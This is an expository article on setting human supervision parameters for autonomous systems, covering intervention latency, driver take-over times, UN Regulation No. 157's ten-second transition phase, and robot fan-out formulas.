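# Setting human supervision parameters for autonomous systems: which human-factors figures carry over between domains

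## What is being set when a person supervises an autonomous system

When a person supervises an autonomous system, the system carries out a task on its own while the person watches and can step in. The system may be a driverless taxi, a warehouse robot or a computer program that books travel and edits files. A hospital technician who watches the heart monitors of many patients does similar work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity to reduce risk, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it.

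When one operator in a control room supervises ten delivery robots, somebody, perhaps the designer, the employer or a regulator, has to choose three numbers before the first shift. The first is the maximum allowed intervention latency, where latency is the time from when a robot needs an intervention to when the operator's action takes effect. The second is the supervisory span, the number of systems or patients one person supervises at the same time. The third is the alarm load, the number of alarms that reach one person per unit of time.

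Nobody can choose these three independently. Suppose each robot raises an alarm every half hour on average and each alarm occupies the operator for two minutes. Ten robots then produce 20 alarms an hour, which take up 40 minutes, so the operator's utilisation (the share of working time that the supervised systems demand) is two thirds. If the alarms come at random, some arrive while the operator is still busy with an earlier one. Queueing theory gives the mean wait as ρs / [2(1 − ρ)], where ρ is the utilisation and s is the time each alarm takes. The mean wait is two minutes with ten robots, four with twelve and fourteen with fourteen. With fifteen robots, the alarms fill the whole hour and the queue grows without end. The example is invented, but waits generally rise steeply as a queue nears full utilisation, and every minute of waiting adds to intervention latency.

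An engineer can reduce the load without changing the span by setting alarms to go off later, when trouble is more certain. There are then fewer false alarms, but the operator has less time to respond to each alarm.

The reported load also depends on what people count and in what unit. The industrial standard ISA-18.2, as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), reserves "alarm" for conditions "requiring a timely response". *Alert*, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), an industry body, defines an alert separately as a change that may need assessment or action when time allows. Two control rooms with identical shifts will report different loads if only one counts alerts. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, lists alarms per day, average and peak alarms per ten minutes, and standing alarms,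 which are those that remain active. A daily average hides the bursts during which queues form.

### The stages of intervention latency

An intervention has six stages: the system sends a signal, the person notices it, understands it, decides what to do and acts, and the action takes effect. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, divides the human part in much the same way in its 2022 guidance on IDHEAS-ECA, a method for estimating the probability that operators fail at a task. It distinguishes detection (noticing cues), understanding (fitting them into a mental model of the situation), decisionmaking and action execution. It adds coordination between teams when one team cannot complete the action alone.

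The first and last stages happen outside the person. EEMUA's *Alarm Response Time* covers the first, which is the interval between a process becoming abnormal and the alarm starting, before anyone has acted. The last stage involves the output equipment, which HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts as part of a safety alarm function, along with the sensors, the alarm and the operator's response. Even if a remote operator presses "stop" promptly, the command has to cross a radio link and the robot has to slow down.

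Published figures cover different parts of this sequence, often under similar names. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* runs from the alarm to the moment when the operator must act to prevent the consequences. Despite its name, it measures the time available to the operator, not the time the operator takes. Take-over time in driving runs from a request or critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press, so it ends before the car has responded. In an NRC document (2008), a reviewer commenting on draft guidance asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?", and wanted to know whether the period began with the event or with its detection. Anyone who borrows a latency figure should check which events mark the start and end of the measurement.

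How long a person takes to notice and understand a situation depends heavily on what they already know. Situation awareness is the person's knowledge of what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. An operator who has followed a robot for the past minute may know that it is waiting at a kerb because a van blocks the crossing. One who has just switched to that robot's camera has to spend some of the available time working this out. Situation awareness also includes knowing the machine's limits. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a self-parking car heading for the unprotected ground around a tree, and argues that the driver should know whether the car lacks the sensors for such a situation or has misread its sensor data.

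The preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set out for oversight fit onto the same sequence. Monitoring has three:

- information availability, which means that the relevant cues reach the overseer in time;
- information detection, which means that the overseer notices them;
- information interpretation, which means that the overseer judges correctly how likely and how serious the problem is.

Intervention depends on oversight capability and intervention feasibility. Oversight capability covers authority, skill, willingness, coordination with others and situation awareness. Intervention feasibility means that an available action would address the risk in the circumstances. When a required condition is missing altogether, the result is worse than a delay. For example, an operator without permission to stop a robot has no intervention latency, because no intervention takes place.

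### Fitting latency into the time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point at which intervention is too late. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that the interval between a cue and the possible failure limits what timely intervention can achieve.

The NRC places both quantities on one timeline. The system time window runs from the start of an event until the action would no longer help, for instance because the reactor core has been damaged. Analysts subtract the delay before the operators receive and acknowledge the cue, and call the remainder the time available. The time required is the time needed to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the action. Intervention latency as defined above includes the initial delay, whereas the NRC subtracts it from the budget. Both methods give the same answer, but combining the latency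 from one with the budget from the other counts the delay twice or not at all.

Latency varies between people and between occasions, so an average is the wrong thing to compare with the budget. Suppose an operator needs 6 seconds on nine occasions out of ten and 20 seconds on the tenth. The mean is 7.4 seconds, which fits inside a budget of 10, and yet one intervention in ten comes too late. The basic condition is that a high percentile of latency must fit within the time budget. For a latency L, a fixed budget B and a tolerable share of late interventions ε, it reads

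P(L > B) ≤ ε.

If ε is 5 per cent, the 95th percentile of latency must be no longer than B, meaning that at least 95 interventions in 100 must have a latency of B or less. Whether 5 per cent is tolerable depends on the harm a late intervention would do and on the alarm load. If all 20 alarms an hour in the control room are genuine, a 5 per cent limit allows one late intervention every hour.

People who never notice an alarm have no response time to record, so a distribution drawn only from those who responded understates response times, and a missed intervention has to count as a late one. Someone who estimates total latency from separate figures for noticing, deciding and acting can add the means, but adding the 95th percentiles gives the 95th percentile of the total only if the slow moments coincide. If the stages vary independently, the sum is usually too high.

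The third complication is that the budget varies too. Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that a single value for the time required can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions. They include the 95th percentile in that warning, alongside the mean and the maximum. The NRC's method therefore uses the whole distribution of time required and of time available, and computes the probability P_t that the former exceeds the latter. It combines this with P_c, the probability that the crew fails in detection, understanding, decision or execution although it had enough time:

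P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

If crews fail in 2 per cent of cases for cognitive reasons and run out of time in 5 per cent, the total failure rate is 6.9 per cent. The percentile condition limits only P_t, the probability of running out of time, so a prompt but mistaken intervention still meets it.

The NRC's 2007 guidance on actions that nuclear operators must take by hand after a fire distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A timed demonstration shows that an action is feasible if the crew finishes within the limit. To call the action reliable, the plant must also allow for differences between crews, for smoke, noise and failing equipment that a rehearsal cannot reproduce, and for the time it takes to recover from an initial mistake.

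Some time budgets have no sharp cutoff because an intervention loses value gradually. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013), which uses the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems as an example, describes the value of an intervention as u(A, H, t), where A is the action, H is the true state of the system and t is the delay. Since the operator does not know H for certain, the expected value weights each possible state by its probability. In time-critical cases that value falls significantly as t grows. Whoever sets the budget therefore chooses when an intervention counts as "too late", and ought to state how much loss of value that choice accepts.

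### Watching, answering and approving

"Supervision" covers three kinds of work, and a figure from one can mislead badly in another.

A person who watches a system continuously has to notice trouble themselves, because the system may give no sign that anything is wrong and will carry on unless they act. Watching in this way differs from operating the machine by hand. Herrmann notes that a driver parking an ordinary car judges and corrects its movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds, while the driver of a self-parking car chooses the space, starts the manoeuvre and interrupts it if, for example, small children approach.

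A person who supervises by answering requests can do other things until the system sends one. This arrangement depends heavily on the system detecting its own difficulties. A robot that doesn't detect its error sends no request, so operators' response times don't capture the failure. While waiting for an answer, a vehicle might stop safely or keep moving, depending on its design.

A person who approves actions beforehand reviews the machine's decision before it is carried out. In Herrmann's example, a warehouse system decides to reorder goods, and someone must be able to check the timing and quantity before the order goes ahead. For software agents that operate a computer, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists previews of the whole plan and confirmation of single steps, and treats them separately from interrupting, pausing or taking over while the agent runs. If the approver does nothing,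 the action normally does not happen, so delay mainly reduces efficiency, provided the situation allows waiting. The air traffic case that Gaube and colleagues work through does not, because an aircraft cannot stop in flight while a controller considers a recommendation.

| | Watching continuously | Answering requests | Approving beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency of 10 seconds | Counts from the need for action, whether or not a signal marks it | Usually counts from the request, so it omits trouble that came earlier | The time for which the work stands still |
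| Span of 10 systems | Ten displays that need attention all the time | Ten possible sources of requests, most of them quiet | Ten sources of decisions that can often wait in line |
| Load of 20 an hour | Prompts that help the watcher, who must also catch what raises no alarm | Nearly all of the supervisory work | Twenty decisions, each of which needs time for a proper check |

A shorter time is generally better in the first two columns, as long as the response is right. In the third column, a short time may be a bad sign, since an approver who takes two seconds over a long plan has probably not read it. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of a system's output.

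One person can hold several roles. In the same paper's medical example, a radiologist uses a diagnostic system, overrides its mistakes and reports recurring faults to the people who maintain it. The maintainers also oversee the system, but they work from aggregate data over days or weeks, so a latency in seconds does not apply to them. Where roles overlap, the alarm load has to include the demands of every role, and a span that is reasonable for someone who only answers requests may be far too large for someone who must also monitor the system.

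### Borrowing a number, a relation or a mechanism

An organisation without measurements of its own will tend to take figures from elsewhere. It can borrow at three levels.

The simplest thing to carry over is a number, such as "10 seconds". This can work within one field, because much else stays the same. According to its statement of purpose, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, the nuclear standard ANS-58.8 gives plant designers time intervals for safety-related operator actions, based on "empirically valid response times". The intervals apply only to a defined class of events in nuclear power plants. A number reused in another field loses that context, and often also the details of when the timing starts and ends and which percentile it represents.

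A relation such as "latency rises with load" gives the shape of a dependence but not its values. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) uses one in a mathematical model of an operator who works with robots. Following earlier work, it assumes that reaction time is a convex function of workload, meaning a curve that bends upwards. Such a curve may fall before it rises, so an underused operator could be slower than a moderately busy one, and "latency rises with load" would hold over only part of the range. The model applies the curve only to the time for sensing and moving, and keeps the expected decision time constant as workload changes. Using the model still requires values for the particular operator, including a sensitivity and a starting utilisation.

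A mechanism is a claim about what causes an effect. For example, returning to a task takes extra time because the person has to rebuild situation awareness after attending to something else. This gives a designer a reason to look for such delays and measure them. However, the mechanism doesn't specify how long the delays are, and a designer needs a figure to set a permitted latency.

It is doubtful whether latencies, relations or mechanisms in human performance should be called "constant". Unlike a physical constant, which has the same value whoever measures it, a latency depends on the people, display, task and amount of practice involved. The NRC lists 20 factors that can change performance, including noise, visibility, training, mental fatigue and time pressure. A relation between two variables may keep its shape across domains but have its turning point at a different value, and a mechanism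 may operate in every domain but have an important effect in only a few.

Nuclear analysts organise the data they borrow from other settings by the factors that affect human performance. The NRC has arranged human-performance data in 27 tables, of which 20 document the effects of such factors and two cover how the time required for a task varies. Jefferson and colleagues start from a distribution of completion times for control-room tasks under simulated accident conditions, which captures the variation between crews, and adjust it for the factors that apply to the case. The procedure assumes that each factor acts about as strongly in the new setting as in the one where its effect was measured.

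## How long drivers take to take back control

Researchers have timed how quickly drivers supervising partly automated cars take back control in well over a hundred experiments. Typically, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, often playing a game or watching a film, while the car drives itself until it issues a take-over request or an obstacle comes into view. The take-over time ends at the volunteer's first input to the controls.

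The driver's duties depend on the level of automation, which the engineering body SAE International grades from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and intervene when necessary, whether or not the car gives a warning. At Level 3 the driver may look away, but the car must issue a request when it meets a situation it cannot handle, and the driver must then take over.

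### What 129 experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments at Level 2 or above, with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean take-over times, one for each experimental condition, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Almost all the experiments took place in simulators, and only five used a real car.

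The 2.72-second average gives every mean equal weight, whether it came from 20 people or more than 100, so it describes the average experimental condition rather than the average driver. The conditions also vary widely. The highest mean comes from an experiment by Politis and colleagues (2018), in which the car counted down from 60 seconds and drivers could take over at any point. One of the lowest means, 0.87 seconds, comes from De Winter and colleagues (2016), who asked participants to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared.

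Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, where everything else stayed the same, to find out what makes drivers take back control faster or slower.

| Difference between the two conditions | Average change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Larger time budget instead of a smaller one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
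| Take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert and without a task | +1.19 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Other traffic around the car | +0.49 s |

The results in the last four rows are each based on five or fewer experiments and are less certain than those in the first five, which are statistically significant. Age had no consistent effect, although some experiments compared groups about 50 years apart.

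Handheld devices seem to slow takeover largely because they occupy the hands. In separate work, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the driving position than to perceive and process the takeover request. A phone in a dashboard mount occupies the eyes as much as a handheld one, but the driver doesn't have to put it down before taking control.

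In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same participants went through several conditions, so many of the recorded responses came from people who had just practised. An owner who has to take over only once in several months is more like a participant making a first take-over than a second, so a mean that combines the two probably underestimates how long that owner would take.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. The model predicts a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds for its reference case, in which a car at Level 3 or above sounds a request in an urgent situation while the driver does a visual task with free hands. Reducing the urgency from high to low raises this to 3.43 seconds, the largest change in the model. A handheld device raises it to 2.71 seconds, and a request without sound raises it to 2.66 seconds.

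### Why more time makes drivers slower

Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Summala drew in a 2000 review of braking in ordinary cars, between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. A driver who has 30 seconds may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel, steps that a driver with 4 seconds skips. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reports that when drivers had 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds to respond, their mean take-over times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds.

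Part of the effect may also be a measurement artefact. If the car hits the obstacle after 3 seconds, nobody can record a take-over time of 5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported means leave out participants who did not react before the collision. Shorter time budgets are likely to exclude more slow responses, which lowers the mean.

Simulator research since then points in the same direction. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, analysed 36 papers and found that take-over time increases with the time budget that the first alert gives. The increase has limits, however. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, list experiments that tested several budgets on comparable drivers. Six of them reported a mean for each budget:

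| Speed | Time budgets tested | Mean take-over times | Budget the experimenters suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s | at least 7 s |
| 110 km/h | 4, 8 s | 2.28, 2.80 s | 8 s |
| 97 km/h | 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s | 7 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s | at least 8 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s | 15 s |

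In two of the six, the extra 3 seconds made almost no difference or came with slightly faster responses. In the experiment at 60 km/h, the mean response time rose as the time budget increased to 11 seconds, then fell at longer budgets. A larger budget usually lengthens the response, but how much varies between experiments.

A measured take-over time partly reflects the time budget the experimenter chose. Drivers who took 3 seconds might have managed in 2 under pressure, so concluding that they need 3 may overestimate the time required. Underestimating it is more dangerous. A mean of 1.14 seconds from an experiment with a 3-second budget shows how fast people respond when a crash is imminent, and Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which such fast responses came with severe braking or steering. They conclude that a low mean take-over time should not necessarily be a design target,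 and that engineers would do better to give drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors.

### The slowest drivers

A time budget is safe only if it covers a high percentile of takeover times, which published averages help estimate only indirectly. The 520 means have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but this measures variation between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers. Adding two standard deviations to the overall mean of 2.72 seconds gives about 5.6 seconds, but we can't work out from that figure how many drivers need longer.

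For that, one needs the spread between people in the same condition. Take-over times are typically skewed, with many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that they follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. These values are assumed, but they are close to a mean of 3.32 and a standard deviation of 1.44 that Körber and colleagues (2016) measured for young drivers in medium traffic. The parameters of the logarithm are then

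σ² = ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) ≈ 0.223 and μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 ≈ 0.987,

and each percentile is exp(μ + zσ), where z is the matching value of the standard normal distribution. The median comes to 2.7 seconds. The 99th percentile (z = 2.33) is about 8 seconds and the 99.9th (z = 3.09) about 11.5 seconds. One driver in 47 needs more than 7 seconds, and one in roughly 370 needs more than 10.

These tail figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about one driver in 650,000 beyond 10 seconds. The average experiment in the meta-analysis had about 35 participants, which is too few to help much in choosing between the two curves at that point. Under the log-normal assumption, fewer than one in ten experiments of that size would include any response longer than 10 seconds.

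The mean takeover time gives some information about the slowest drivers. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times more variable. A designer who adds the 1.33 seconds for a handheld device to a high percentile will therefore probably add too little. If the standard deviation in the example stays at half the mean, raising the mean from 3 to 4.33 seconds raises the 99th percentile from about 8 to 11.6 seconds, an increase of 3.6 seconds.

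Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time budget from their data. They write that crashes may come from responses beyond the 99.999th percentile, for instance when the driver has fallen asleep. That percentile is 20 seconds in the log-normal example, but a curve fitted to awake volunteers cannot predict how long it takes to wake a sleeping driver.

### Simulators and real roads

Experimenters use simulators because they cannot ethically steer a volunteer towards a real obstacle. But volunteers in a simulator know they are in no danger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this low sense of risk could discourage a fast response, which would make simulator times too long.

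Simulator fidelity did not significantly predict take-over time in the meta-analysis's statistical model. Mean take-over times averaged 2.67 seconds in desktop simulators, 2.84 in simulators with a car cabin or a wide view, and 2.57 in motion simulators and the five real cars combined. Soares and colleagues did find shorter take-over times and fewer crashes in low-fidelity simulators, but they grouped experiments by overall set-up. The low-fidelity group also had simpler scenarios and no secondary task, either of which could explain the result. Only eight of their 36 papers reported a crash rate.

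Take-over times are much lower in actual vehicles. Favarò and colleagues (2019) reported 1,143 take-overs from four vehicle manufacturers, with mean times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the 2.72 seconds of the meta-analysis. They suggest that times on the road can differ substantially from those in simulators.

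The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the road, because the manufacturers' drivers, vehicles and reasons for taking over all differed from those in the experiments. If the drivers were watching a prototype they expected to fail, they resembled attentive Level 2 drivers more than someone absorbed in a film. The meta-analysis shows that expectation and practice alone can shorten takeover times by half a second to a second. It would be risky to conclude from the 1.14 seconds that ordinary owners respond faster on the road than volunteers do in the laboratory.

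The direction of each effect probably carries over from simulator to road. Zhang and colleagues argue that the times they report may be wrong for real cars, but that a handheld device should still make drivers slower to take back control.

### From take-over time to time budget

A driver who first touches the brake after 3 seconds has not yet avoided anything. The car still has to slow down or change lanes, and the driver may still be working out what is happening. Liang and colleagues therefore write the time budget as a sum:

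time budget = take-over time + take-over buffer.

The buffer is the extra time a designer adds to cover everything after the driver's first input, as well as errors in predicting how long that input will take. Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from ten experiments in which researchers suggested a budget, compared with an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. By this estimate, the larger part of the budget comes after the point when most studies stop timing.

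The 6-second average needs some caution. Of the eleven experiments in the review's table of budgets, eight ended with a recommendation for the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. Finding that 7 seconds works better than 4 shows that 4 is too short, but not that 7 is enough. One experiment recommended 15 seconds, and without it the mean buffer would be about 5.3 seconds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) addressed this more directly by comparing buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds against a collision rate they had fixed in advance, and found that the minimum was 4 seconds.

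Even at the smaller figure, a driver needs 4 seconds after the first input, so the 10-second budget in the earlier example leaves 6 seconds to make that input. Under the assumed log-normal distribution, one driver in 23 would take longer than that, compared with one in 370 if all 10 seconds were available for the first input.

Experimenters have most often given distracted drivers 7 seconds to take back control. Gold and colleagues (2013) tested that value at 120 km/h and observed that drivers still had low situation awareness. The experiments that Liang and colleagues list suggest time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which vary partly because the teams used different scenarios and defined success differently. Wan and Wu (2018) tried budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient take-over. When Yin and Pan (2020) asked older drivers about their experience,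 the drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Liang and colleagues suggest that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Outcomes improve with more time up to a peak, after which extra seconds add no safety and begin to reduce comfort and efficiency. A driver who receives a request long before anything is visible may also take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The improvement before the peak has good experimental support, but the decline after it is more speculative. Liang and colleagues present the curve as qualitative and call for experiments to measure it. They expect only a moderate decline because safety stays high after the peak. Designers who are unsure are therefore likely to do less harm with a time budget that is somewhat too long than with one that is too short.

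### Ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulators have had to choose a number despite this variation. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed for long periods without driver input. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation first came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

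The regulation calls a take-over request a "transition demand" and the time it lasts the "transition phase". A demand can follow from a planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit where the automated stretch ends, or from an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. As soon as the car issues the demand, it must suspend any film or game on its built-in displays. If the driver does not resume control during the transition phase, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure to minimise danger to its occupants and other road users. It can stop in places such as the emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane.

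Under the rule adopted in 2020, a car whose driver does not respond must wait at least ten seconds after the transition demand starts before it begins this manoeuvre, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 take-over studies in 2017 and also thought that ten seconds seemed adequate, though the drafters may not have taken the number from that review.

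The legal ten seconds differ from a ten-second budget in a simulator in what happens when the time runs out. In many experiments, a driver who hasn't responded by then hits a stationary vehicle. Under the regulation, the car keeps driving during the transition phase and has to manage all situations, including failures, and its demand must not endanger anyone. A driver who needs 12 seconds would respond after the car had already started its minimum risk manoeuvre. In the log-normal example, the one driver in 370 who misses the limit would therefore cause an unnecessary stop instead of a crash. Late responses still matter because stopping in a motorway lane is also risky.

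The car also has to handle emergencies that leave no time for a handover. The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the collision, and provides for the system to make an emergency manoeuvre in that case. At 130 km/h, stopping at 5 m/s² takes about 130 metres, which the car would cover in 3.6 seconds without braking. About a quarter of the drivers in the log-normal example would not have touched a control by then. To give a driver ten seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle at that speed, the car would have to recognise the obstacle from 361 metres away.

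The speed limit has changed most since the regulation began. The original text capped the system at 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h. They also added provisions on lane changes and minimum risk manoeuvres, according to *UN R157*, an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' online register of vehicle rules. The register's summary lists no change to the ten seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) lists a later supplement, on engine restarts and lane changes, as adopted.

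A broader regulation may soon cover some of the systems now under Regulation No. 157. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and circulated it as draft Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted unless enough parties object within six months. Under a proposed amendment, Regulation No. 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems already approved under the new rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments*, 2026).

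### A fixed number or an adaptive one

Liang and colleagues argue against fixed time budgets. A budget that suits a distracted driver in heavy traffic is longer than an attentive driver needs on an empty road. The right budget also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer.

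Predicting how much time a driver will need is difficult because the car has to do it before it issues the request, using whatever its sensors can detect about the driver. Liang and colleagues rate steering wheel and pedal sensors as widely validated for this purpose, but class gaze-tracking cameras and wearable devices that estimate mental state as still emerging. If an adaptive system mistook a drowsy driver for an alert one, it would shorten the time budget when the driver needed longer.

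A fixed number avoids that dependence. An approval authority can check with a stopwatch whether a car waits ten seconds, and every manufacturer faces the same test. Drivers can learn what to expect, even when they change cars. After a crash, investigators can compare the car's log with a known requirement. If the car had computed its own time budget, they would have to argue over whether its prediction was reasonable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this legal problem and call for budgets that outsiders can audit.

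The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because the ten seconds are a minimum. A car can issue its demand early when it knows a motorway exit is several kilometres ahead, and it can allow extra time when it detects a phone in the driver's hand, if it can keep driving safely for longer. The case for lengthening the time budget is strong, because a wrong prediction reduces comfort somewhat. The case for going below the minimum is much weaker, because the gain is a few seconds of convenience and the experiments provide little evidence about the slowest drivers, whom the minimum is meant to protect.

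## How many robots or vessels one operator can handle

The driver of a partly automated car supervises one machine, but a company that runs robots usually wants one person to supervise several, because it saves little if every robot needs its own operator. How many a person can handle depends on how long each robot can work alone and how much attention it needs when it cannot. Researchers use these two factors to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one operator can run effectively.

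*Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) cites cases ranging from one robot that needs two or three operators to one operator with 12 to 16 robots. Much of the difference comes from how well the robots navigate and handle their equipment without help.

### From neglect time to fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines neglect time (NT) as how long a robot's average effectiveness takes to fall to a minimum acceptable level after its operator stops attending to it. Effectiveness, for instance speed towards a target, falls because a neglected robot may move well for a while and then drift off course or stop at an obstacle. The designer sets the minimum, and a stricter one gives the same robot a shorter neglect time and a lower fan-out.

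Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must attend to the robot to bring it back to an acceptable level. One full cycle lasts IT + NT, and the robot occupies the operator for IT of it. Olsen and Goodrich call the resulting share of the operator's time the robot attention demand:

RAD = IT / (IT + NT).

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20, each robot takes 20/80, or a quarter, of the operator's time. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

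FO = 1 / RAD = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

One operator can handle four robots if each works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. While the first robot works alone, the operator has time to help the other three before the first needs help again.

This schedule works only if the robots need help in strict rotation, each needs exactly 20 seconds, and the operator switches between them instantly and never rests. Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction time to rise as the team grows, because the operator has more robots to keep in mind. If it rose from 20 to 25 seconds, fan-out would fall to 3.4.

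A variant of the formula handles robots that stop working while they receive instructions. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time:

FO = AT / IT, where AT = O × IT + NT.

O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot keeps working. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so O is 1. With the figures above, activity time is then 80 seconds and fan-out is 4, as before. A factory robot that stands still during set-up has an O of 0, so its activity time is 60 seconds and its fan-out is 3. The operator can still look after four such robots, but one is always standing still. Anyone who borrows a fan-out figure should therefore check whether it counts all the robots assigned to the operator or only those at work.

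### What the maze experiments measured

Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Participants saw only the areas a robot had already visited, and they directed each robot by dragging its goal across the screen. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle. Others bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer to the goal, and the most capable planned a path around any obstacles within sensor range.

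Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race each other for cash prizes. They gave each person 10 targets and 18 robots, deliberately more robots than anyone could use, and took the average number of active robots as the fan-out.

| Type of robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
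| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The same method of control thus gave values between one and nine. Even within one laboratory task, there was no typical number of robots that a person could supervise. The fan-out of the planning robots rose by almost 80 per cent when there were fewer obstacles, and fell by more than a fifth when participants had to scroll to see the whole maze.

The experiments support the equation only in part. Most of the interaction happens in the operator's head, so Olsen and Wood could not time it directly. They calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out, then checked whether the result was the same for all three types of robot, as it should be if it depends only on the interface. On the full-size display, the differences were not statistically significant. On the smaller one, the simple robots took more effort than the others. This calculation can show that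 the figures are roughly consistent with each other, but not that a separate measurement of interaction time would predict the right fan-out.

Fan-out is also a poor measure of how much work gets done. In a further test, Olsen and Wood changed the robots' speed. Bouncing robots had a fan-out of 4.44 at the lowest speed and 1.62 at five times that speed, because a slow robot takes longer to run into trouble. A manager could raise the supervisory span by slowing every robot down, but the search might then take longer.

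Motivation also affected the results. Olsen and Wood first paid students to take part individually, and several made no serious effort. The races produced much higher and more uniform values. An operator in the sixth hour of a shift may be closer in motivation to the paid students than to someone competing for a prize.

### Adding the time robots spend waiting

Robots often need help at the same moment, and operators don't always notice that a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both kinds of delay to the formula for operators of uncrewed aircraft. They define waiting time as

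WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA.

WTQ is time in a queue, when an aircraft waits because the operator is solving another one's problem. WTSA is time lost to poor situation awareness, when an aircraft waits because the operator has not realised that it needs attention. The sums run over all such episodes. Waiting time then joins interaction time in the denominator:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

The aircraft also waits while the operator works out a solution and sends the command, but this time is already part of IT. If the robots in the earlier example each wait 20 seconds, the result is 60/40 + 1 = 2.5, so the operator can handle two robots instead of four. If 15 of those 20 seconds pass before the operator notices the problem, a clearer display that eliminated that delay would raise the result to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4 without any improvement to the robots.

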